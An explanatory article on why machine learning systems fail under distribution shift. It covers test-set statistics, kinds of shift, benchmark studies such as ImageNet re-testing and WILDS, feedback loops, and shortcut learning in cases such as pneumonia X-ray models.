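# Why machine learning systems fail outside ideal conditions, and what the record of real-world AI incidents shows

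## How learned systems are built and tested, and what "brittle" means

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Engineers use it for tasks whose rules nobody can fully state, such as recognizing an animal in a photograph, transcribing speech or steering a car through traffic. These systems can be brittle, meaning that they do very well in testing but fail in use after a change in their surroundings, sometimes one that a person would hardly notice. Public catalogues now collect reports of harm involving AI systems, and brittleness is an obvious possible explanation for many of them. Judging whether it is the right one requires knowing how developers build and test these systems, and a definition of brittleness that excludes other kinds of failure.

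### Training and test sets

Suppose an animal shelter wants software that sorts its intake photographs into cats and dogs. The developers collect several thousand photographs and attach the correct answer, called a label, to each. They pick a family of possible rules, now usually a neural network, which is a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Without anyone supplying a definition of a cat, a training program then adjusts the numbers until the formula's answers agree with the labels as often as possible.

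Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes training as selection among candidate rules, and luck can affect which rule is selected. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after watching each candidate take one shot. If enough poor archers try out, one will probably hit the bull's-eye by accident and be chosen. A rule can match the training photographs by accident in the same way. In the extreme case, a program stores every training photograph and gives each new one the label of its nearest match. It makes no errors on the training photographs, since each is its own nearest match, so its perfect score is no guide to how well it will label new photographs.

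Developers therefore hold some photographs back. They fit the rule on a training set, choose between versions of it on a validation set, and score the final version on a test set they have not used before. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data this way the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. If the shelter's classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, the developers report an accuracy of 95%.

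Calling a set of photographs a "test set" does not guarantee a fair score. Suppose the developers dislike their score, try a different method, and keep whichever does better on the same 1,000 photographs. As Seldin points out, they have now used those photographs for selection, so the winning score is probably too good. They need new photographs to get an unbiased score.

### What a test score measures

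Write $x$ for a photograph, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the classifier. Let $\ell(f(x), y)$ be the penalty for an answer: 0 if it is right, 1 if it is wrong. The measured error on $n$ test photographs is the average penalty,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

which for the shelter is 50/1,000, or 5%. The developers care about a different quantity, the expected error:

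$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right].$$

Here $P$ is a probability distribution, which specifies how often each kind of photograph appears with each label. The expected error, which nobody can observe directly, is the error rate the developers would measure on an endless supply of photographs from $P$.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what has to hold before anyone may read the measured error as an estimate of the expected one. The test data must be independent of the classifier, there must be enough of them, and they must be independent draws from one and the same distribution. Statisticians shorten that last requirement to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. The lecture notes *From Gaussian processes to feature learning* (2026) happen to use cats and dogs to explain it. A toad among the photographs comes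 from some other distribution, so the draws are no longer identical; a photograph that appears twice breaks independence. (Twenty frames of the same spaniel are worth little more than one.)

A larger test set lets developers claim a lower expected error for the same measured error. If they choose a classifier before opening a test set of $n$ photographs, the chance that its expected error exceeds its measured error by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If the shelter's developers accept a 5% chance of being wrong, 1,000 photographs give an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.039, so they can claim an expected error below roughly 9%. With 10,000 photographs and the same measured error, they could claim about 6%. If they had instead scored 100 classifiers on the 1,000 photographs and kept the best, the bound on the probability would be 100 times larger, and they could claim only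 about 11%. Seldin warns that the same problem arises across a whole field when many research groups compete on one public dataset and publish their best results, and considers many popular datasets "heavily overfitted" for this reason.

So the 95% supports only a claim about average accuracy on new photographs from the same source. The errors could all fall on one breed. The figure also doesn't show how serious the errors are, because the 0-or-1 penalty treats every mistake alike. In Seldin's example of a fire alarm, a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000, but each counts as one error in the accuracy figure.

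Most importantly, the score applies only to photographs drawn from $P$. When the camera, the animals or the staff change, new photographs come from a different distribution $Q$, and the relevant number is $R_Q(f)$. A million more test photographs from $P$ would shrink the margin $\varepsilon$ almost to nothing but would not change the difference between $R_P$ and $R_Q$. Using a system can itself cause such a change. Seldin notes that past traffic on a computer network can predict which link will be congested, but the prediction no longer holds once operators use it to reroute traffic.

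Piratla (2023) observes in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* that the same-distribution assumption often fails outside the laboratory. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the assumption "broken beyond repair" for systems that generate text or images, partly because each answer in a conversation depends on the answers before it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that scores on benchmarks, the standard public tests, do not by themselves reliably predict real-world behavior.

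### The ideal conditions

Behind a test score that carries over into use lie four conditions. For the shelter they look like this:

- The inputs stay stable. Next year's photographs come from the same camera, in the same light, with the same mix of animals.
- The labels are correct. If staff had mislabeled 5% of the test photographs, a perfect classifier would score 95%.
- The target measures what the shelter wants. Species is a fine target for counting cats and dogs. It is a poor one if the real question is which animals can share a kennel.
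- People use the classifier within its operating conditions: the inputs, users, surroundings and procedures for which its makers designed and approved it. Here that might mean one animal per picture, indoors, with a member of staff confirming each answer.

A held-out test set does not reveal a badly chosen target or consistent labeling mistakes, because the test labels have the same flaw as the training labels and the classifier scores well by reproducing it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says test sets should be "representative of conditions of expected use". That is sound advice, but it does not help with conditions nobody expected.

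### What "brittle" means

Brittleness is a sharp or unexpected drop in a system's performance when conditions differ from those in which its developers built and tested it. If the shelter moves its intake desk outdoors and accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, the classifier is brittle.

The word "brittle" comes from materials science. *Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hereshey and Vosburgh, 1999) calls a system's performance within tolerance "hardness" and its performance outside tolerance "ductility", and defines brittleness as the ratio of hardness to ductility. The shelter's classifier, with 95% accuracy indoors and 60% outdoors, would have a brittleness of about 1.6. A classifier with 85% accuracy indoors and 80% outdoors would have a brittleness of about 1.1. The shelter's classifier is more accurate on the indoor test but less accurate outdoors, which can't be seen from the indoor test results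 alone.

*Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) describes robustness, the opposite of brittleness, as a matter of degree. It also cautions that some changes make a task harder for anyone. No system or person can tell a cat from a dog in a black photograph, so the fair comparison is with what another system could have done under the same change. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the significance of a change in the data depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to them. A new floor in the intake room, for example, changes every photograph but may cause no failures.

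How sharp is the drop in practice? Jensen and colleagues write of performance "cliffs", over which systems fall with little warning. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, went looking for the cliff and mostly found a slope. Lohn took a thousand photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and degraded them in ten ways (blur, noise, darkening, patches over part of the picture and so on), each at ten strengths. Five well-known neural networks then classified the results without any retraining. Accuracy fell quickly for some kinds of damage and slowly for others, and many small patches did more harm than one large patch of the same total area, but on the whole the decline was gradual. Published results for the speech recognizer Deep Speech 2 pointed the same way:

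| Recordings | Deep Speech 2, words wrong | Human listeners, words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reading aloud | 5.15% | 5.83% |
| Indian-accented English | 22.89% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise | 21.59% | 11.84% |

Noise hurt the machine's performance much more than the listeners', while accents hurt both about equally, though Lohn notes that the machine's training data may have included similar accents.

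This is good evidence against the idea that learned systems collapse as soon as conditions become unfamiliar, but it is weaker evidence about any single case. Average accuracy over a thousand photographs can decline gradually while the answer for one photograph flips from right to wrong in a single step. Lohn also increased one kind of damage at a time, whereas a move to a new site changes many things at once. The definition above says "sharp *or unexpected*" because a gradual decline that nobody measured can do as much harm as a sudden one.

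### Failures that are not brittleness

Ordinary error is the 5% of mistakes already counted in the classifier's test score. If the classifier mislabels 50 of the next 1,000 photographs from the same desk and camera, its accuracy has not dropped. A system that isn't brittle can still be too unreliable for its job. A classifier with 95% accuracy that reads ten frames a second makes a mistake every two seconds on average. Lohn calculates that at this speed it would need 99.999997% accuracy to stay within one failure per thousand hours, a lenient limit by aviation standards.

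Bias here means error that falls systematically on one group. Suppose hairless cats make up 4% of arrivals and the classifier labels every one of them a dog. They account for 40 of the 50 errors in the test, and accuracy stays at 95% year after year. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, attribute this pattern to groups with too few examples in the data, and recommend measuring performance for each group. Bias and brittleness can be hard to distinguish. Piratla cites speech recognizers that got 4% of words wrong for American English and between 11% and 55% for Indian accents. This gap is brittleness if the developers trained and tested only on Americans and then launched in India. It is bias if Indian speakers were a small share of the data all along, in which case breaking down the original test results by accent would have revealed it.

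Sources differ on whether brittleness includes vulnerability to deliberate attack. For example, an attacker could add noise to a photograph of a dog, too faint for a person to see, and make a classifier label it a cat. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) counts such tampering as a form of brittleness. Jensen and colleagues leave it to the field of security, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists it separately from unfamiliar operating conditions. Lohn remarks that nobody calls cars brittle because anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid. The narrower usage, which excludes attacks, seems better for explaining accidents. Natural conditions such as snow are not chosen to confuse a camera, but an attacker looks for the pattern that would confuse it most, so a failure rate measured in natural conditions does not indicate what an attacker can achieve.

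Misuse means using a system for a purpose it was not built for. If the shelter uses the classifier's output to decide which dogs are likely to bite, it will make bad decisions, but the classifier's performance has not dropped, because nobody ever measured its performance at that task. Saria and Subbaswamy blame many such mismatches on poor documentation. Misuse and brittleness can also occur together, as when staff take the classifier outdoors against its instructions and its accuracy drops sharply.

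### The 2016 statement of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is an influential early paper by researchers at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. It lists five research problems behind accidents, defined as harmful and unexpected results from a system whose designer intended something else. One of the five is "distributional shift", a difference between the data in training and the data in use. The paper illustrates this with a fictional cleaning robot. The robot might learn on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well, then damage an office by using them. It might also encounter an office pet, which was absent from its training, and wash it with soap.

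"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed that a system in a new setting should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The second requirement was more original. The paper warned that learned systems may not only do poorly on unfamiliar data but also "wrongly assume that their performance is good". Some of the researchers had seen this in their own speech recognizers, which were trained on clean recordings and then misheard noisy ones with high confidence. Similarly, the shelter's classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog", so it labels a photograph of a toad as one or the other, and nothing in the output marks the label as a guess. A wrong medical diagnosis with a high confidence score may likewise never reach a doctor for review. The paper's evidence was thin, consisting of an invented robot and some personal experience,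 and it gave no estimate of how often such failures occur.

Later critics objected to the focus on designers and their intentions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the other four problems with real cases and concluded that the reported failures were "hardly ever attributed to a technological malfunction" but to how companies, operators and users dealt with the system. The paper used only a handful of hand-picked cases, so it cannot establish how common this is. One of the cases, though, looks much like a shift in the data. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer after a new drug won approval based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had the disease, but four cases were too few to change the recommendations of IBM's Watson cancer adviser.

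## When the world differs from the training data

When the data in use come from a distribution $Q$ instead of the test distribution $P$, how much a classifier's error changes depends on what differs between the two. Researchers sort the possibilities by splitting the distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ into two parts, in either of two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

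Here $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ is the right answer for input $x$. $P(y)$ is how often each answer is the right one, and $P(x \mid y)$ is how often each input occurs among cases where $y$ is the right answer.

### Three kinds of shift

Piratla lists three standard kinds of distribution shift. In each, one part changes and its partner stays fixed.

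- In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. The animal shelter buys a new camera and its photographs come out darker, but a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat.
- In label shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ does not. In kitten season, cats go from half of the shelter's arrivals to four-fifths. They look the same as ever.
- In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes but $P(x)$ does not. A website predicts from a house's description whether it will sell above the asking price. Interest rates rise, and the same kinds of houses, with the same descriptions, now mostly sell below it.

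Real changes often mix these types of shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) notes that many shifts in medicine are concept shifts, which happen when a hospital changes a clinical procedure or how it defines a diagnosis.

Covariate shift can do harm even though the right answer for each input stays the same, partly because a classifier makes more mistakes on some inputs than on others. If $e(x)$ is its chance of error on input $x$, its expected error in use is the average of $e(x)$ over $Q$, so the error rises when difficult inputs become more common. If a local breeder closes down and hairless cats rise from 4% of arrivals to 20%, the classifier that labels every hairless cat a dog makes 200 such errors per 1,000 photographs instead of 40. Its accuracy falls from 95% to about 79%, though it treats each kind of animal exactly as before.

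Another reason, according to Piratla, is that a classifier may rely on shortcuts, which are input features that go with the right answer only by coincidence in the training data. It then fails on data where the coincidence doesn't hold.

### The same detector at two base rates

Label shift can ruin a system's usefulness without changing its accuracy. Suppose a detector that reads scans for a disease flags 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). The developers tested it on a set in which half the patients were sick, but a clinic uses it for screening, where one patient in a hundred is sick.

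| Per 10,000 patients | Half are sick | One in 100 is sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 500 | 990 |
| Alarms that are right | 90% | 8.3% |
| All answers that are right | 90% | 90% |

With sensitivity $s$, specificity $t$ and a share $\pi$ of sick patients, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-t)(1-\pi)}.$$

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of disease by $0.9/0.1 = 9$. Even odds become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11.

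The model is as accurate as before, but accuracy is a poor measure at the clinic, where a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. If the clinic knows the new base rate, it can calculate the probability that an alarm is correct without retraining the model, though its doctors must still check eleven false alarms for every real case. The calculation also assumes that sick patients look the same in both places. If screening catches the disease earlier, when the signs are fainter, sensitivity will also fall.

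### Rebuilding ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested how much accuracy models lose on new data intended to match the original test data. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections on which researchers had competed for almost a decade, by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period. At least ten paid workers looked at each candidate and marked whether it showed a given object, such as a toucan. The team then chose 10,000 photographs that workers had selected about as often as the originals, removed wrong labels by hand, and ran published models on them.

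Every model's accuracy fell. On ImageNet it fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the model with the best original score went from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10 it fell by 3 to 15 points.

Chance could not explain this, because with 10,000 photographs it moves a score by only about one point either way. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting to the old test sets, which Seldin believes is widespread, was also an unlikely cause. The latest models came from the most rounds of tuning, so overfitting should have made their scores drop the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This pattern did not exclude a form of overfitting that produces the same drop in every model's score.

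Their leading hypothesis is that the new photographs were slightly harder, because of small differences in how people had chosen them. To see how much selection matters, they made two more test sets from the same pool of candidates:

| New ImageNet test set | Average share of workers selecting each photograph | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
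| Only photographs that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets have correct labels and come from one website, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. That makes the hypothesis plausible, but nobody identified why some photographs were harder. They may not be harder for people. In a first check on CIFAR-10, people's average accuracy was about the same on the old and new images on which the models did worst.

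### Damaged images and real changes of place

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, deliberately damaged ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. They tested networks trained only on clean images. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, got 23.9% of clean photographs wrong. Their figures imply that it got an average of about 61% of the damaged ones wrong, ranging from about 32% for changes in brightness to 77% for one kind of noise.

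The study also tested whether more accurate networks were more robust. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in image recognition, had an error of 43.5% on clean images and about 79% on damaged ones. ResNet-50 had lower error on both, but damage raised its error by about 37 percentage points, compared with about 35 for AlexNet. Error rose less in some larger and newer designs.

Lohn found that average accuracy mostly declined gradually as damage increased. Individual answers can be unstable even when the average changes gradually. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured this instability using short sequences in which a photograph changed slightly from frame to frame. When the scale changed, a smaller network, ResNet-18, gave a different answer from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time.

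Artificial damage is easy to control, but robustness to it may not carry over to other changes. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, separate corruption of the data from changes in the mix of cases, and cite studies in which models that were robust to a changed mix remained vulnerable to corruption. Koh and colleagues therefore assembled WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. Six of them show the range:

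| Task | What is new | Measure | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumors in tissue images | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in wildlife photographs | Camera location | Score averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads in field images | Country | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
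| Spotting toxic comments | Focus on one group | Average accuracy, then accuracy for the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Completing computer code | Software project | Accuracy on certain names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

A gap like this can mislead if the new cases are harder. Wheat grows more densely in some countries, for example, and dense wheat is harder to count. For the wheat dataset, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the new countries, then tested both models on images from those countries. The second model scored 63.3 and the first 49.6, so most or all of the gap comes from what was missing in training. The tumor comparison is weaker because its two scores come from different hospitals' slides.

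The collection also shows that changes can combine. In the satellite data, the difference between regions appeared only in data from later years. Three training methods designed to cope with shifts mostly failed to beat ordinary training. The exception was the comment data, where one method raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 56% to 70%.

WILDS can't show how often shifts do harm in general, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which accuracy fell. They also list real shifts that caused no large drop, including recognizing objects in driving scenes from new locations and many changes of product category or year in online reviews. In data on New York police stops, accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training a model specifically on the worst-served group did not help. Koh and colleagues attribute the differences to noisier records for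 the groups with lower accuracy, possibly a result of biased policing, rather than to a shift.

### Accuracy on a line

If a developer can't test a model in every hospital, can the home test at least show which model to send? Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy before a shift against its accuracy afterwards. For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line:

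$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on } Q) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on } P) + v.$$

$\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where one more point of accuracy is harder to gain. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and for 98.4% of the variation on satellite images.

Recht and colleagues had already sketched how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each model has a skill $s$. If a model's chance of getting an image right depends only on its skill minus the image's difficulty, its accuracy on the whole test set is

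$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

On the stretched scale, accuracy on any test set is then a linear function of skill, so accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. Harder images lower the line without changing the order of the models. The sketch assumes that the same images are hard for every model. Recht and colleagues offer it as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

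Where models follow the line, developers can pick the one that scores best on test data from the training source, but they should still expect it to lose some accuracy on data from elsewhere. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, Miller and colleagues found that longer training, different settings or more data from the same source moved a model along the line, not above it. For the wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

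For tumor detection, a model's accuracy on familiar hospitals barely predicted its accuracy on a new one. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than a coin toss, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs.

The relation can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make models with higher test accuracy do worse after a shift. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a simple linear classifier must have a large error after a shift. The line is common in fairly clean benchmark data, but a developer who wants to rely on it for a new task has to check that it holds for that task.

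### Recent models for tables

Most of these experiments used images, but lenders, hospitals and governments mostly keep their data in tables. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine recent models for such data. Like language models, the models are large networks trained in advance on broad collections of data. A user supplies a table of labeled rows, and the model predicts labels for new rows without further training.

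The team tested models on three datasets. In the first, on repayment of home-equity loans, the shift changed the share of good borrowers. In the second, on high lead levels in children's blood, it changed household poverty. For the third, on voter turnout, the team held back the southern United States for testing. The team measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing scores 0.5. The shifts lowered ROC-AUC by between 0.003 and 0.060, with the largest losses on the lead data and the smallest on the voting data. Models that did better before a shift tended to do better after it.

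These losses are small next to those in WILDS, but ROC-AUC doesn't measure the whole problem. It compares positive cases with negative ones without accounting for how common each is. The disease detector above would have the same ROC-AUC at both base rates, even though the share of its alarms that were right fell from 90% to 8%. The shift in the loan data was a change in the base rate, so ROC-AUC leaves out the most predictable harm. The unshifted loan test set also has only 278 rows, so chance alone could easily move its score by 0.03.

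Loza and colleagues write that every model got worse on every dataset, but also report that some improved slightly. Two models have no voting results because they needed too much computing power. The conclusion that training on real rather than synthetic tables does not make models more robust is uncertain, because the team counts one model, TabFM, as trained on real data but describes its training data as synthetic.

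### Faults in the data pipeline

Data can also change solely because they are recorded differently. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which a switch between two electronic health record systems lowered a model's performance.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One month, recorded listening falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software that matches listening records to accounts may have failed for some users and filled in zeros. Those users are as likely to stay as before, but their records look like those of people who have lost interest. The input data can look the same in both cases. In the model's data, the fault looks like concept shift because a recorded zero no longer predicts leaving as it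 did, although the link between real listening and leaving is unchanged.

The company can't just check the predictions, because it learns who left only weeks later. It has to estimate the model's current performance from older data with known outcomes, and the standard ways to do so assume a cause. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, which suits a change in the population. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and carries over the old outcomes, which suits a recording fault. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each estimate was from the true F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms:

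| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed matching of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Assuming the wrong cause was worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

Their own method handles the two causes separately. Engineers first use the pipeline's logs to find what broke and how widely, such as the share of accounts for which matching failed. They then reproduce the fault in old data with known outcomes by blanking the same share of records. Next they reweight the old cases to resemble the current population, using only information that the fault did not affect. Finally, they run the model on the altered data and score it. To estimate how much a repair would help, they run the test again with that fault repaired.

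Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing data, the method's estimates of the F1 score were off by an average of 2.6 points out of 100, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. In a twelve-week simulation of the music service, the method also helped rank repairs. In week 6, user profiles were missing for a substantial share of accounts, but restoring them would have improved performance only slightly. Correcting a mislabeled payment type would have improved it more.

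The method missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish. The test conditions also favored the method, because the researchers inserted the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had correctly identified each fault. Nobody has yet shown how well the method works on real breakdowns.

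### Systems that change their own data

A deployed system can also cause the shift. For example, Seldin's congestion forecast stops being true once operators reroute traffic because of it. The problem is harder to notice when developers retrain the system on data it has influenced. Saria and Subbaswamy call these feedback loops dangerous and give predictive policing as an example.

Suppose two districts each have 100 offenses a month. By chance, police recorded 55 in the north last month and 45 in the south, so the program sends patrols north. Police record 60 of every 100 offenses where they patrol and 30 where they don't, so next month's records show 60 offenses in the north and 30 in the south. After the developers retrain the program on these records, it rates the north as twice as dangerous. If they hold back some of the new records to test it, the program passes, because those records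 contain the same distortion.

A hospital alarm can create the opposite feedback loop. It picks out patients who are likely to deteriorate, nurses treat them early, and many recover. In the new records, the same warning signs are followed by better outcomes, so $P(y \mid x)$ has changed because the alarm worked. A model retrained on those records without information about the treatment would rate the signs as less dangerous and stop flagging patients who still need help.

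People may also adapt to a system on purpose. Blanchet and colleagues mention government aid programs as a documented case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once decisions depend on it.

More data of the same kind will not break such a loop. In the policing example, sending some patrols to districts at random would give the developers records that do not depend on the program's predictions, but a hospital can't withhold treatment at random for the same purpose. Saria and Subbaswamy recommend that developers draw a diagram of what causes what in their data, including the decisions people make, and mark the links that are likely to change. They can then build a model whose predictions do not depend on those links, though this protects only against changes that somebody thought to put in the diagram.

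## Why good data does not prevent failure

A change of place or time often does harm because a model relied on something that changed. The obvious remedy is better data, meaning more examples with more accurate labels. But a model can learn the wrong thing from data that are accurate and plentiful, for three reasons:

1. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature has anything to do with the task.
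2. Real datasets contain features that predict the label there and not elsewhere.
3. A test set from the same source contains the same features, so a model that relies on them scores well.

Such features are called shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples. A network that recognizes cows in pastures can fail to recognize a cow on a beach, because grass was a good sign of a cow in the training photographs. A network may also label an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep". Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one maze experiment seemed to distinguish colors they should barely have been able to see, but the experimenters found that they were telling the paints apart by smell.

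All of these failures can happen even when every label is correct. Labels can also accurately record the wrong thing, as when recruiting software learns from past hiring decisions, but models can learn shortcuts even when the target is right.

### A shortcut with the better test score

Suppose the animal shelter's staff usually photograph cats on a table and dogs on the floor, and half of the arrivals are cats. The shape of the ears indicates the right species in 90% of photographs, since ears are sometimes folded or out of frame. The background indicates it in 98%. If the two go wrong independently, 1,000 photographs divide like this:

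| | Background right | Background wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ears right | 882 | 18 |
| Ears wrong | 98 | 2 |

The ears and the background point to different labels in 116 photographs, and the background is right in 98 of them. The most accurate rule that uses these two features therefore relies on the background alone. A larger dataset would only give more precise estimates of the same percentages.

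Then the shelter buys a second table, and staff photograph every animal on a table. The background rule now labels every animal a cat and is right 50% of the time. The ear rule is still right 90% of the time, but the developers rejected it because the background rule scored 98% on their test to the ear rule's 90%. If a share $q$ of photographs comes from the new arrangement, the background rule's accuracy is $0.98(1-q) + 0.5q$, which drops below the ear rule's 90% once $q$ exceeds one-sixth.

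Real networks combine many features, so the accuracy of most of them doesn't drop to chance when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues constructed an exception by training a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other positions.

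The network could have passed the first test by judging shape, judging position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures favored shape. The network learned to use position partly because its design gives every pixel its own weights. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns all over a picture, could not have relied on position.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

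Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

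A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had a ROC-AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the higher score required no medical skill. Mount Sinai supplied about nine in ten of the pneumonia images and only one in five of the others, so rating every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image gives a ROC-AUC of 0.861.

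Networks can easily tell which hospital an image came from. A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because on average almost three-quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

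Within a single hospital, the source of an image doesn't help a network detect pneumonia, and the pooled network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The main fault was therefore in the test score of 0.931, which probably overstated how well the network could detect pneumonia. In Indiana, the pooled network did at least as well as networks trained only at the NIH (0.725) or only at Mount Sinai (0.756), but Indiana had just 39 pneumonia images, so all three networks' scores there are uncertain.

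To check the cause, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but its division between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | ROC-AUC at those two hospitals | ROC-AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
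| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gap disappeared when the rates were equal, which is strong evidence that the networks had been using the hospital as a shortcut. Balancing the data is less impressive as a remedy, since the gap closed mainly because the score at the two training hospitals fell. The scores in Indiana also rose, but by amounts that chance could explain.

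The labels in this study were not perfect either. Software extracted most of them from radiologists' reports, and at Mount Sinai it was more likely to count a possible disease as present. Studies of COVID-19 are a clearer example. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published models used comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 patients are adults, a model can score well by distinguishing adults from children, even when every label is correct.

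Some shortcuts work in every hospital, so testing a model at a new hospital does not reveal them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the tube. It would then miss untreated patients in an emergency room, who most need the diagnosis.

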